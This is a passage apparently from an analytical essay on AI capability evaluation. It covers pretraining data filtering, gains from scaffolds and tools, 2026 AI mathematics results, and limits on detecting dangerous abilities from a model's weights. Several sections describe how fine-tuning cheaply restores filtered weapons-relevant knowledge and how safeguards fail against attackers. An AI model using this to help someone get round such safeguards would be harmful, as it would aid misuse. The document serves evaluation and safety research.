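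The jumps coincided with changes in which positions the attention heads attended to. Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy before a jump and made up to 16 of its heads attend to the same positions as the later copy's heads. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had the rest of what the task required. That doesn't make the ability latent in the earlier copy, because the patch sets where each head attends in that particular prompt, and it comes from a model that has already learned the task. The method also can't forecast a jump, since a tester would need the later copy first.

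### Models that have never seen the subject

Researchers can come closer to proving that a model lacks an ability by training it on data with the relevant subject removed. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded every pre-training document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered data and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on all of it, unfiltered.

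The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, the filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their multiple-choice scores were harder to interpret, because always picking the longest option on the original test gives 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

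Training on unrelated text distinguished missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, those originally trained on filtered data did not improve on the dangerous questions. Models trained on unfiltered data and then subjected to circuit-breaking quickly regained their performance. The Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught them the subject, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. An evaluator could use the same test on any model that fails a task, although a model that doesn't improve may still have the knowledge.

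O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, or about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards gave way within a few hundred steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that the computing for one such run would cost about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. An attacker may care only about that cost, even though the text would run to hundreds of megabytes, far more than the few hundred bytes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed to bring out school mathematics.

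Filtering doesn't remove everything either. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored around chance on two medical exams, but it still predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. To reach normal performance on medical text, it needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning.

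Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that predict protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on viruses, and hurt larger models more. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even at the largest size. The fine-tuning needed for recovery, as a share of pre-training, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments but rose in Maiwald and colleagues'. Both results provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

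Pairs of filtered and unfiltered models also provide the control that ordinary fine-tuning tests lack. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. This raised the correlation between the filtered model's predictions for viral proteins and laboratory results from 0.141 to 0.214, still 0.091 below the unfiltered model's correlation after the same training. Part of the skill therefore carried over from non-viral proteins, and the remaining gap came from the unfiltered model having seen viruses in pre-training.

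Training every large model twice would be expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines knowledge of a subject to chosen weights during training, so that developers can remove those weights afterwards. The method removed that knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did when some documents were mislabeled. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a related method produces versions of a model with and without an ability from a single training run, and that these versions closely match the results of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

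A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still be able to use it when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put each abstract in the prompt with its question. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because they had learned to read scientific text from the rest of their training data. Circuit-breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

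## Tools, scaffolds and other resources outside the model

Anyone who puts the right abstract in the prompt can get answers about the missing biology from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but it would be odd to say that the models already knew it. In such cases the ability belongs to the system made up of the model and the software, tools, documents and people around it.

### What each addition leaves for the model to do

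*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these experiments as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities. The methods it lists range from better prompts to internet access and groups of agents. Some of these give the model no information about the task, while internet access can supply the entire answer, so it helps to treat the two kinds separately.

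| Addition | Examples | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Code interpreter, longer written reasoning | Turn the problem into a correct program or argument, and notice when a result makes no sense |
| Information | Web search, documents in the prompt | Ask for the right thing, recognise it among the results and apply it |
| Memory and retries | A file of notes, repeated attempts with error messages | Decide what to record, find it again, and change course after a failure |
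| Other agents or people | Copies of the model, a specialist model, a human expert | Ask questions that the helper can answer, and fit the answers together |

A code interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model has to choose what to calculate. Longer reasoning adds only time, because the model still writes every step itself. So an ability that appears when the model reasons for longer was already latent, provided the tester's budget covers the extra tokens. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in two 4.5-hour sessions, without the internet or any other tools.

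A model with web search can find a solution instead of using the ability that a tester wants to measure. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the evaluator complains that the model often found existing write-ups of problems it was supposed to solve on its own. New problems reduce this risk, because search is unlikely to find a finished solution, though it might still turn up a useful theorem. Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, tested two OpenAI models on problems written for the purpose, with and without web search.

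Retries depend on a signal that an attempt has failed, such as the tests that picked out Codex's correct programs. Groups of agents need a similar signal to choose among their solutions. xAI, the developer of Grok 4, suggested that Epoch AI approximate the model's multi-agent version by sampling the ordinary version several times and looking at the best solution. This approximation works only if the agents can pick out their best solution as well as a human evaluator can.

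Human help is the hardest outside resource to account for afterwards. The First Proof challenge consisted of ten research problems whose solutions had not been published, and its rules prohibited human assistance. The Stack reported that OpenAI thought its model might have solved five, but that researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear record of the transcripts. A remark such as "try induction" may be a minor hint or the main idea of the proof, and nobody can tell which without the transcript. OpenAI later found a method that needed no human intervention, but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

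### Why written steps and memory enlarge what a model can solve

Longer reasoning can help for a mathematical reason. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input gives the model more to process but no more consecutive steps in which to process it.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve when they answer immediately within a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input and a gate can count how many of its inputs are on. The class includes multiplying two long numbers but, under a standard conjecture, not tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

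Tracking the cups becomes easy if the model writes down their order after every swap. Each new token gets its own pass through all the layers, so the model only has to apply one swap at a time. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 60,000 consecutive layers of computation instead of 60.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, relates the number of steps a transformer writes to the problems it can solve. The table gives their results for an input of length *n*, except for the last row, which comes from other work. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for polynomially many steps.

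| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory |
| About *n* | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking the cups, and possibly some harder ones |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
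| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal assume a fixed number of layers and internal numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Some of their positive results also need a slight change to how layers rescale their values. The positive results mean that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, don't imply that training will find them.

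The limits concern inputs of unlimited length, so they rarely explain a particular failure. A moderately deep network could track the cups through 20 swaps without writing anything down. A score of zero on immediate answers is therefore weak evidence about what the same weights can do when the model can write out its reasoning first.

An external memory can also expand what a model can compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that any deterministic language model with a limit on its input length is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states. He combined Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B with a read-write memory and a specific set of prompts. With no change to the model's weights, the system could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models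 are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model without external memory, which instead needs to write a chain of thought of unlimited length.

Schuurmans's result shows less about language models than it seems to, because a system can be computationally universal even if its model contributes very little. His Turing machine has 15 states and two symbols, so the model has to respond to at most 30 different situations, which a lookup table with 30 rows could also do. The universality comes from the memory and the loop, and whoever writes the program provides the algorithm.

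### How large the gains have been

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare these additions on one scale. It defines the compute-equivalent gain of an addition as *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C*′ is the training compute that would have given the same score without the addition. For example, if a model trained with 10^22 operations scores 60% with a tool, and a model without the tool needs 10^23 training operations to score 60%, the gain is 10.

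Davidson and colleagues used published results and ran no experiments. They looked for cases where a model with an addition, such as a tool, beat a larger model without it. This comparison usually gives only a lower limit on the gain from the addition. For example, Toolformer had 6.7 billion parameters and could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

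| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on one set of questions | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
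| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Agent with memory and sub-tasks (LATS) | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |

These figures describe old models, and each one applies to benchmarks that suit what was added. A calculator, for example, doesn't improve a model's grammar. Toolformer was also fine-tuned to use its tools, so some of its gain may have come from the changed weights. Still, the low training costs matter for safety, because far more people can afford to add a tool to a model than to train a larger one.

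Compute-equivalent gain is undefined for some kinds of information. If a task needs a password that someone set yesterday, no amount of earlier training could have supplied it, but a one-line document containing the password is enough.

More recent experiments with fixed weights suggest that how much an added resource helps depends on whether it supplies what the model lacks. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped far more with facts the models had encoded than with facts they had not, so more computation was a poor substitute for missing information. Similarly, Wang, Ma and colleagues' roadmaps helped much less when they came from a different problem. Software can also matter, as it did for the model that completed exploits in ExploitBench only with its developer's own scaffold.

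### Dividing the credit

Often no single share of a system's success can be credited to the model, because a better model may make better use of the same tools. If a developer changes both the model and the scaffold, a tester can check for this by running all four combinations of old and new on the same tasks.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 10% |
| New model | 20% | 60% |

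The new scaffold alone adds 8 points and the new model alone adds 18, but together they add 58. The remaining 32 points appear only when both are present, and any rule for dividing them between the scaffold and the model would be arbitrary. A tester who had only the results from before either change and after both could not tell that the two changes interacted.

According to the four results, someone who has the old model and can copy the new scaffold will reach 10%. If the new scaffold were kept secret, users of the new model would reach only 20%, at least until somebody else built a good scaffold. AISI similarly notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power, so they can't all build the same system around a given model.

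### Two mathematical cases from autumn 2026

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that the theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about random data. Under the theorem, a conventional computer can estimate a quantum computer's answer on most inputs without vastly more reads of the data.

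PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes an in-house research system that ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. PSI then gave the system related open problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is strong evidence about the system that produced it, but much weaker evidence about the model by itself. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes that he doesn't know what role PSI's harness (its scaffold) played compared with the model. The run took three days, but it used more than one instance of the model, so its length doesn't measure the total work. The proof also builds on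 ideas that several mathematicians had already published. Those ideas could have come from the model's weights or from documents supplied during the run, so the proof alone doesn't show whether the weights contained them.

PSI could separate the contributions of the model and the harness by giving the same model only the conjecture and an equal budget, then running the harness with an older model. If the model also found a proof without the harness, the harness may only have saved time or money. If the model failed many times, that would suggest the harness contributed more.

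OpenAI's release a month earlier is easier to attribute to a model. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it soon withdrew three manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This largely rules out teams of agents and human guidance during the attempt as explanations for most of the results.

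It doesn't rule out tools, because a single agent can run programs, search for papers or check drafts in Lean after one prompt. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that outsiders didn't know the procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after checks. This is a fair objection to crediting the weights alone. He also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, which goes too far, since 372 successes in about 4,000 problems is a success rate of roughly 9%. That is the rate per problem, which equals the rate per attempt only if each problem was attempted once.

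The prompts could also have contained substantial help. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. They add that one of the most important results, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from the standard procedure, so the description of a single prompt and a single agent doesn't cover every result in the release.

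OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If the unsuccessful problems used about as much each, the whole effort took around 32 hours for each problem that produced a result. That is still little computing for research mathematics, but the 32-hour figure is the relevant one for somebody who doesn't know in advance which problems the model can solve.

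OpenAI's September proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, used a very different set-up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that this system ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The October announcement links its description of the model to the September page, which suggests that both used the same model or closely related ones. If so, similar weights solved one problem with thousands of agents and hundreds of others with one agent each. Determining whether Navier-Stokes needed thousands of agents would also require knowing how a single agent did on it with a comparable amount of computing.

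Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, since he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. Its absence does not show that PSI's harness made the difference, because PSI used another company's model and probably a different budget, and OpenAI may not have tried the conjecture at all.

### Testing with a stand-in for the missing resource

Before a resource exists, a tester can often measure how well a model would use it by simulating a perfect version. The model sends its request through the same kind of interface the real tool would have, and a person, a program or an answer key returns the correct response. O'Brien and colleagues' abstracts were in effect the output of a perfect search engine, and Wang, Ma and colleagues' roadmaps approximated a perfect planner.

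Suppose a model sends the right request 90% of the time and, given a correct response, uses it properly 70% of the time. With a helper that always responds correctly, it succeeds 63% of the time. If the real tool responds correctly to 80% of good requests, the system should succeed about 50% of the time. Without the tool the success rate may be zero, so adding it would produce a large jump that the tester could have forecast from the unchanged weights.

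The 63% ceiling applies to one use of that kind of helper. With three independent tries and a way to recognise success, the system with the imperfect tool would reach 88%. A different tool might also take over more of the work, for instance by deciding what to ask for. Testers need to keep the finished solution out of what the stand-in returns. Comparison runs in which the stand-in returns nothing help show how much the model depends on the helper.

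Testers can also invent a tool, write a manual for it and see whether the model learns to use it. Because the tool appeared in no training document, success is evidence of a general skill at learning new tools. A model with that skill is more likely to be able to use the next real tool, at least if its interface is similar to the invented one's.

Testers cannot simulate a perfect helper when nobody knows the correct response. Before November 2026, for example, no tester could have supplied the missing steps of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Now that the proof is public, researchers could give parts of it to models trained earlier and see how much help each one needs to finish. They would learn something about those models, but too late for the results to have served as a warning.

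AISI suggests that elicitation experiments might serve as an inexpensive proxy for future capabilities. This seems most plausible when the missing resource is computation, since a later model may do unaided what today's model does only with a calculator or many retries. It is less plausible when the missing resource is information that doesn't exist yet or a kind of tool that nobody has thought of. Testing the base model can't show what such a tool will do or when somebody will build it. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" for future improvements, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, but the size of the buffer has to be a guess for a tool nobody has imagined.

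## Which routes can be detected in principle

Even with better tests of the base model, developers would still have to guess about tools that nobody has imagined. A short argument shows that, for some routes to success, no measurement on the base model could give a warning, however large its budget. Developers need to know which routes the argument covers.

### Identical weights, different futures

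The first premise is that the result of a base-model measurement depends only on the weights, the test inputs and the budget. Sampling makes the result random, but two testers who run the same test on the same weights have the same probability of getting each result. The premise also covers probes and brief fine-tuning, because the tester's training examples count as test inputs.

The second premise is that some routes also depend on something people add after the test, such as a tool, a document or training data. The third is that two futures can have the same weights but differ in what people add.

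If all three premises are true, each measurement result is as likely in one future as in the other, so the result alone can't show which future will happen.

Suppose two laboratories download the same open model in March and test whether it can find security flaws in one make of industrial controller. The model fails every trial at both laboratories. In June the first laboratory obtains the controller's unpublished manual, and its copy of the model starts to succeed. The second laboratory never sees the manual, and its copy is still failing in December. Whether a tester in March had predicted success or failure, the prediction would have been wrong for one of the laboratories. A million more samples or a better probe wouldn't have helped, because both laboratories would have got the same results, apart from chance.

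The two copies must have the same weights, which a shared name doesn't guarantee. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a newer checkpoint (saved copy) of Claude Mythos Preview that completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks. No model had completed one of these attacks before, and the newer checkpoint did so in three of ten attempts. Testing the older checkpoint was in effect testing a different model with the same name.

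Scores can also change a great deal when the weights really are the same. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models to write a harness to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people in short scenarios believe or want. Each builder model saw 195 sample questions with answers. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, mostly by moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. Builders that reasoned for longer wrote better harnesses, so two laboratories could get quite different results from the same small model, depending on which builder they could use.

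This experiment also suggests a limit to the third premise. GPT-5.4-mini was itself one of the builders, and every builder improved the score. If a model can write its own harness, any laboratory or tester can get that harness by asking the model for it. So something counts as an outside addition in this argument only if the model can't produce it within the test's budget.

### Whether a model will succeed and whether it could

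Taken literally, the argument also rules out detecting successes that come only from more attempts, which a tester can detect in advance. Suppose one laboratory later makes a million attempts at a task and the other makes ten. Their weights are the same, so no base-model measurement can show which laboratory will see a success. But a tester could have found out in March that the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, by making the extra attempts without knowing who would later make them. The tester needs no new information to do this, but would need the manual to test the model with it.

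It helps to split the forecast into two parts. If *θ* stands for the weights and *a* for what people add (which may be nothing), then

P(success) = Σ P(*a*) × P(success | *θ*, *a*)

where the sum runs over every possible addition. Tests of the base model can help to estimate P(success | *θ*, *a*) for any addition that the tester can supply or imitate. They are little help with P(*a*), which depends mostly on people's plans, budgets and discoveries. If a laboratory has a 30% chance of getting the manual, and the model would succeed 60% of the time with it and never without it, the overall chance of success on one attempt is 18%. A tester with a realistic imitation of the manual could estimate the 60%, but would need to get the 30% from somewhere else.

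A successful trial proves that a model has a capability, so evaluations can set a lower bound on what it can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can't set an upper bound or reliably forecast the capabilities of future models. One of their reasons is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out a model's best performance. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of security flaws when a benchmark's developers first tested it. With a later scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

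Better elicitation would weaken that reason. A more determined team might have written a similar scaffold before the first test, which would have made the gap smaller. The argument from identical weights would hold even if elicitation were perfect, because a tester can't elicit the contents of an unpublished manual from a model that has never seen it. But this argument is narrower, since it doesn't apply to additions the tester can supply.

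### Whether additions follow a trend

One objection is that additions may improve scores at a regular pace, so a developer could forecast their effect without knowing what the additions will be. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) shows how such a forecast might work. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, then uses that rating to predict how well the model will do as an agent.

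A forecast like this can be useful, but it doesn't refute the argument, because it is based on the history of many models, not on a measurement of the one in question. The two laboratories' copies have the same release date, so they would get the same forecast.

The effects of additions haven't been very regular so far either. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using tasks for a general assistant such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points if runs spoiled by a software defect are excluded, or by 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, which would have made it easier to put an upper limit on the effect of future scaffolds. But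 at the harder level, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a better scaffold. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the way the scaffolds organised the work can't explain the whole gap. This matters little for forecasting, since tools are additions too.

Some gains have been much smaller. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built several agents on GPT-4 and tested them on 195 tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the rate only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. METR (2026) found that Claude Code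 and Codex, the developers' own agent software, did no better than METR's standard scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

These results give the objection some support, but there are clear exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo had also been through OpenAI's post-training, yet Project Naptime's scaffold still raised its score sharply. Starace cites another case, in which stronger elicitation raised an older Claude model's score on a software benchmark from 33% to 62.2%. A developer could reasonably expect the next scaffold to add little on average, but would be unwise to rely on that for any single dangerous task.

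Few people have tried to estimate how fast additions improve over time. Davidson and colleagues left this to future research. Eli and Joel later attempted a forecast in a draft on the AI Alignment Forum, but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. Even a reliable forecast might not give a warning in time. Developers often watch for "precursor" capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better elicitation method could bring out both at once.

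### Whether a perfect helper can stand in

Another objection is that testers can imitate an addition instead of waiting for it. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that study natural hazards and other Earth systems, uses four imitation helpers. One names the relevant files, another the useful kinds of tool, and a third supplies a short plan. The fourth explains what each source is for and adds some intermediate quantities. None gives away the answer, and the model, tools and budget stay the same. *EarthVerse* treats the results as a diagnostic upper bound and doesn't present the setup as one to deploy.

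This answers the argument well when the tester knows what kind of help is coming. But the results hold only for that kind, and they don't show whether a particular laboratory will get that help.

Without a stated kind of help, the method has no natural stopping point. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, gave software agents five kinds of hint taken from the reference solutions and tests:

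- tests that reproduce the fault or check the new feature
- tests that must keep passing after the change
- the places in the code to edit
- the code that runs around those places
- the functions to use

With all five hints, every tested combination of model and benchmark reached a success rate of at least 97%. On bug fixes, the tests that reproduce the fault alone raised the rate from 23% to 67%, while the tests that must keep passing raised it only to 29%. A model with an ideal helper can therefore complete almost any software task in these benchmarks, but a developer can learn almost nothing from this about what the model would do with the helpers it will really have.

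Real helpers were much less useful than ideal ones. When a stronger model wrote the tests meant to reproduce the fault, the weaker model's success rate rose by 19 to 28 points, depending on the benchmark. Only about a fifth of agent-written tests fully reproduced the fault. The weaker model gained at most 4 points when it wrote its own hints, so most of the benefit came from outside the weaker model.

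Li and colleagues could build ideal hints because somebody had already fixed the software, but no tester can do that for an unsolved problem. Likewise, testers can imitate the manual in the example only if they know roughly what such manuals contain.

### Whether a stronger test team can stand in

People who make additions have limited skill, time and money. If a test team is better than all of them and still can't get a model to succeed, the remaining additions might seem safe to ignore.

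Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the performance a model might achieve in deployment. This is stricter than the usual meaning, because a team can try hard to bring out a model's best performance and still fall short. Shah and colleagues note that there is always some further way to improve performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop. A conservative standard would require testers to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker would. Shah and colleagues think this probably goes too far, and leave open how much effort is appropriate.

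The objection is strong when the attacker is known. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. Testers also can't easily show that they are better than a hostile government, because its abilities are secret.

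Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set a slightly lower standard in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They require the test team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the system, but they expect the team to miss the best scaffold for a task. A developer would then have to show that the model is far enough from being dangerous that better scaffolds would not make it so, or monitor progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model if necessary. Withdrawal works only if the developer still controls the weights.

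The objection is much weaker when the model stays in use for years. Redwood Research points out that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. That community publishes many of its tools, so an attacker doesn't have to be as skilled as the community.

Suppose 10,000 developers work with a model for a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of inventing a scaffold that makes a dangerous task possible. Somebody will almost certainly invent it, since the chance that they all fail is about 0.005%. A test team of 20 people who are each ten times as likely to find it has only an 18% chance. The true gap may be smaller because real developers copy each other's ideas, so their chances aren't independent. But even a team far more skilled than any individual attacker could miss a scaffold that the attacker will be able to download next year.

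Even the most skilled testers cannot make up for missing information, such as an unpublished manual or measurements from an experiment that nobody has run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related but more practical point, that AI systems have too many possible uses for testers to anticipate every failure before release.

### Verdicts on the six routes

In the table, a route is "detectable" if an affordable measurement can show that the base model already has what the route requires. It is "detectable only given a stated class of additions" if the tester must first specify what people will add, then supply or imitate it. It is "undetectable from the base model" if nobody can both specify the additions and supply or imitate them at the time of the test. These labels don't indicate whether anyone will take the route.

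| Route | Measurement | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare success becomes common | Many samples and a reliable checker | The model already writes complete solutions | A success rate too low for the number of samples, or a better prompt | Detectable | Experiment |
| Step reliability rises | Success rate of each step, including after the model's own earlier steps | How close the model is to completing the whole task | Recovery from errors, and paths that avoid the tested steps | Detectable if the steps are known | Experiment, mostly on artificial tasks |
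| Hidden knowledge is unlocked | Varied prompts, written reasoning, brief fine-tuning, and probes with controls | The information is in the weights, although a probe can't show that the model is able to use it | Knowledge that needs an unguessed prompt or that resists fine-tuning | Detectable | Experiment |
| Known skills are newly combined | Tests of single steps, followed by a few worked combinations | The model has the parts and can learn to join them with this much help | Other training methods, and skills that appear only inside longer solutions | Detectable only given a stated class of additions | Experiment, on small models |
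| Training adds a skill | Fine-tuning a copy on the planned data, or on a sample of it | The model can learn the skill from such data | More data, or data of another kind | Detectable only given a stated class of additions; undetectable from the base model if the data are unknown | Experiment for known data; argument for unknown data |
| Outside resources are added | Trials with the resource or an imitation of it | The model could use that kind of resource | Resources that do more of the work, or work in another way | Detectable only given a stated class of additions; undetectable from the base model if nobody can imitate the resource | Experiment for known resources; argument for unknown ones |

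A test can miss a route that is detectable in principle. It may be too small to catch a rare success, such as Claude Opus 4.6's early Firefox exploits, or it may rely on prompts when a password-locked model needs fine-tuning to reveal its capability. Testers can fix these problems by running a larger test or fine-tuning the model.

Tests of step reliability can show that a model is close to completing a long task, but the date of its first success still depends on what the developer does next.

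Combining known skills is the hardest route to classify. In Qu's experiment, reinforcement learning improved only one of three models that had practically identical test results beforehand. The three models had different weights, so a finer measurement could in principle have told them apart, unlike in the otherwise similar example of the two laboratories.

Even so, the tester has to specify the training, because success also depends on which problems and rewards the developer chooses. A high score before that training doesn't reliably predict a high score after it. Qu cites work in which some copies of a model scored higher than others after fine-tuning, but lower once all the copies had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

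The "undetectable" verdicts are supported by argument because no experiment can test them directly. To measure how a model performs with an unknown addition, the experimenter would need to have the addition, and it would then no longer be unknown. Researchers can retest a model once an addition becomes available, as when Project Naptime's scaffold showed what an earlier test of GPT-4 Turbo had missed. A retest can prove that the first testers missed something, but not that they had no way to find it.

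Many successes will need more than one route, and the route that is hardest to detect then limits how much warning testers get. Suppose that to control a chemical plant, a model needs a new simulator and also needs to carry out each step more reliably. Tests of individual steps can show that the model is nearly reliable enough, and an imitation simulator can show that it would know how to use a real one. But if nobody has thought of using a simulator, testers will see only that the model carries out most of the steps and never completes the task.

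## Designing the assessment

No test can cover an addition that nobody has thought of, so a developer who cites a model's failures as evidence of safety should say which additions they tested, how much use they assumed, and when the conclusion expires. The verdicts on the six routes suggest testing the model as it stands first, then with things that real users might add.

This example uses a harmless task and invented results to show how the numbers relate to each other. An archive wants a catalogue record for each of its thousands of eighteenth-century letters. Suppose that a correct record would be dangerous, and that in March a developer wants to show that its model can't produce one.

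### From steps to tools

The developer first breaks the task into steps. The model has to read the names, places and date in the handwriting, find the people in the archive's index, work out when an undated letter was written, and put the results into the archive's file format. An archivist has already catalogued a few thousand letters, so a program can check the model's answers against her records, which she never put online.

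Next comes the sampling budget, which should depend on expected use. Suppose a typical user has 20 letters and tries each one once, and the developer will accept at most a 10% chance that any of the 20 records is correct. The success rate per letter then has to be below about 0.53%. If *B* is the expected number of attempts and *τ* the accepted risk, the number of trials that must all fail to show this with 95% confidence is

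*n* = *B* × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *τ*)

At a 10% risk, *n* is 569 for a user with 20 letters and nearly 57,000 for a user with 2,000. In the example, the model fails all 569 trials, so a developer who stopped testing here would conclude that the model was safe.

The developer then tests each step separately, supplying the correct results of the earlier steps. The developer also gives the model a correct transcript of each letter and lets it do the last three steps in one run. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials.

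| Test | Model as it stands | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Read the handwriting | 0% | 0% |
| Identify the people | 70% | 80% |
| Work out the date | 60% | 75% |
| Write the record in the archive's format | 20% | 95% |
| Last three steps in one run, with a transcript | 8% | 50% |

Reading the handwriting is the only step the model always fails. After fine-tuning, the product of the last three rates is 57%. The measured rate is 50%, and the difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that the model has trouble combining the steps.

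The developer fine-tunes the model on 500 of the archivist's records and keeps them separate from the test letters. Most of the gain comes from learning the file format, which the model had not seen before. Whether the training taught the format or revealed it doesn't matter here if users can do the same training.

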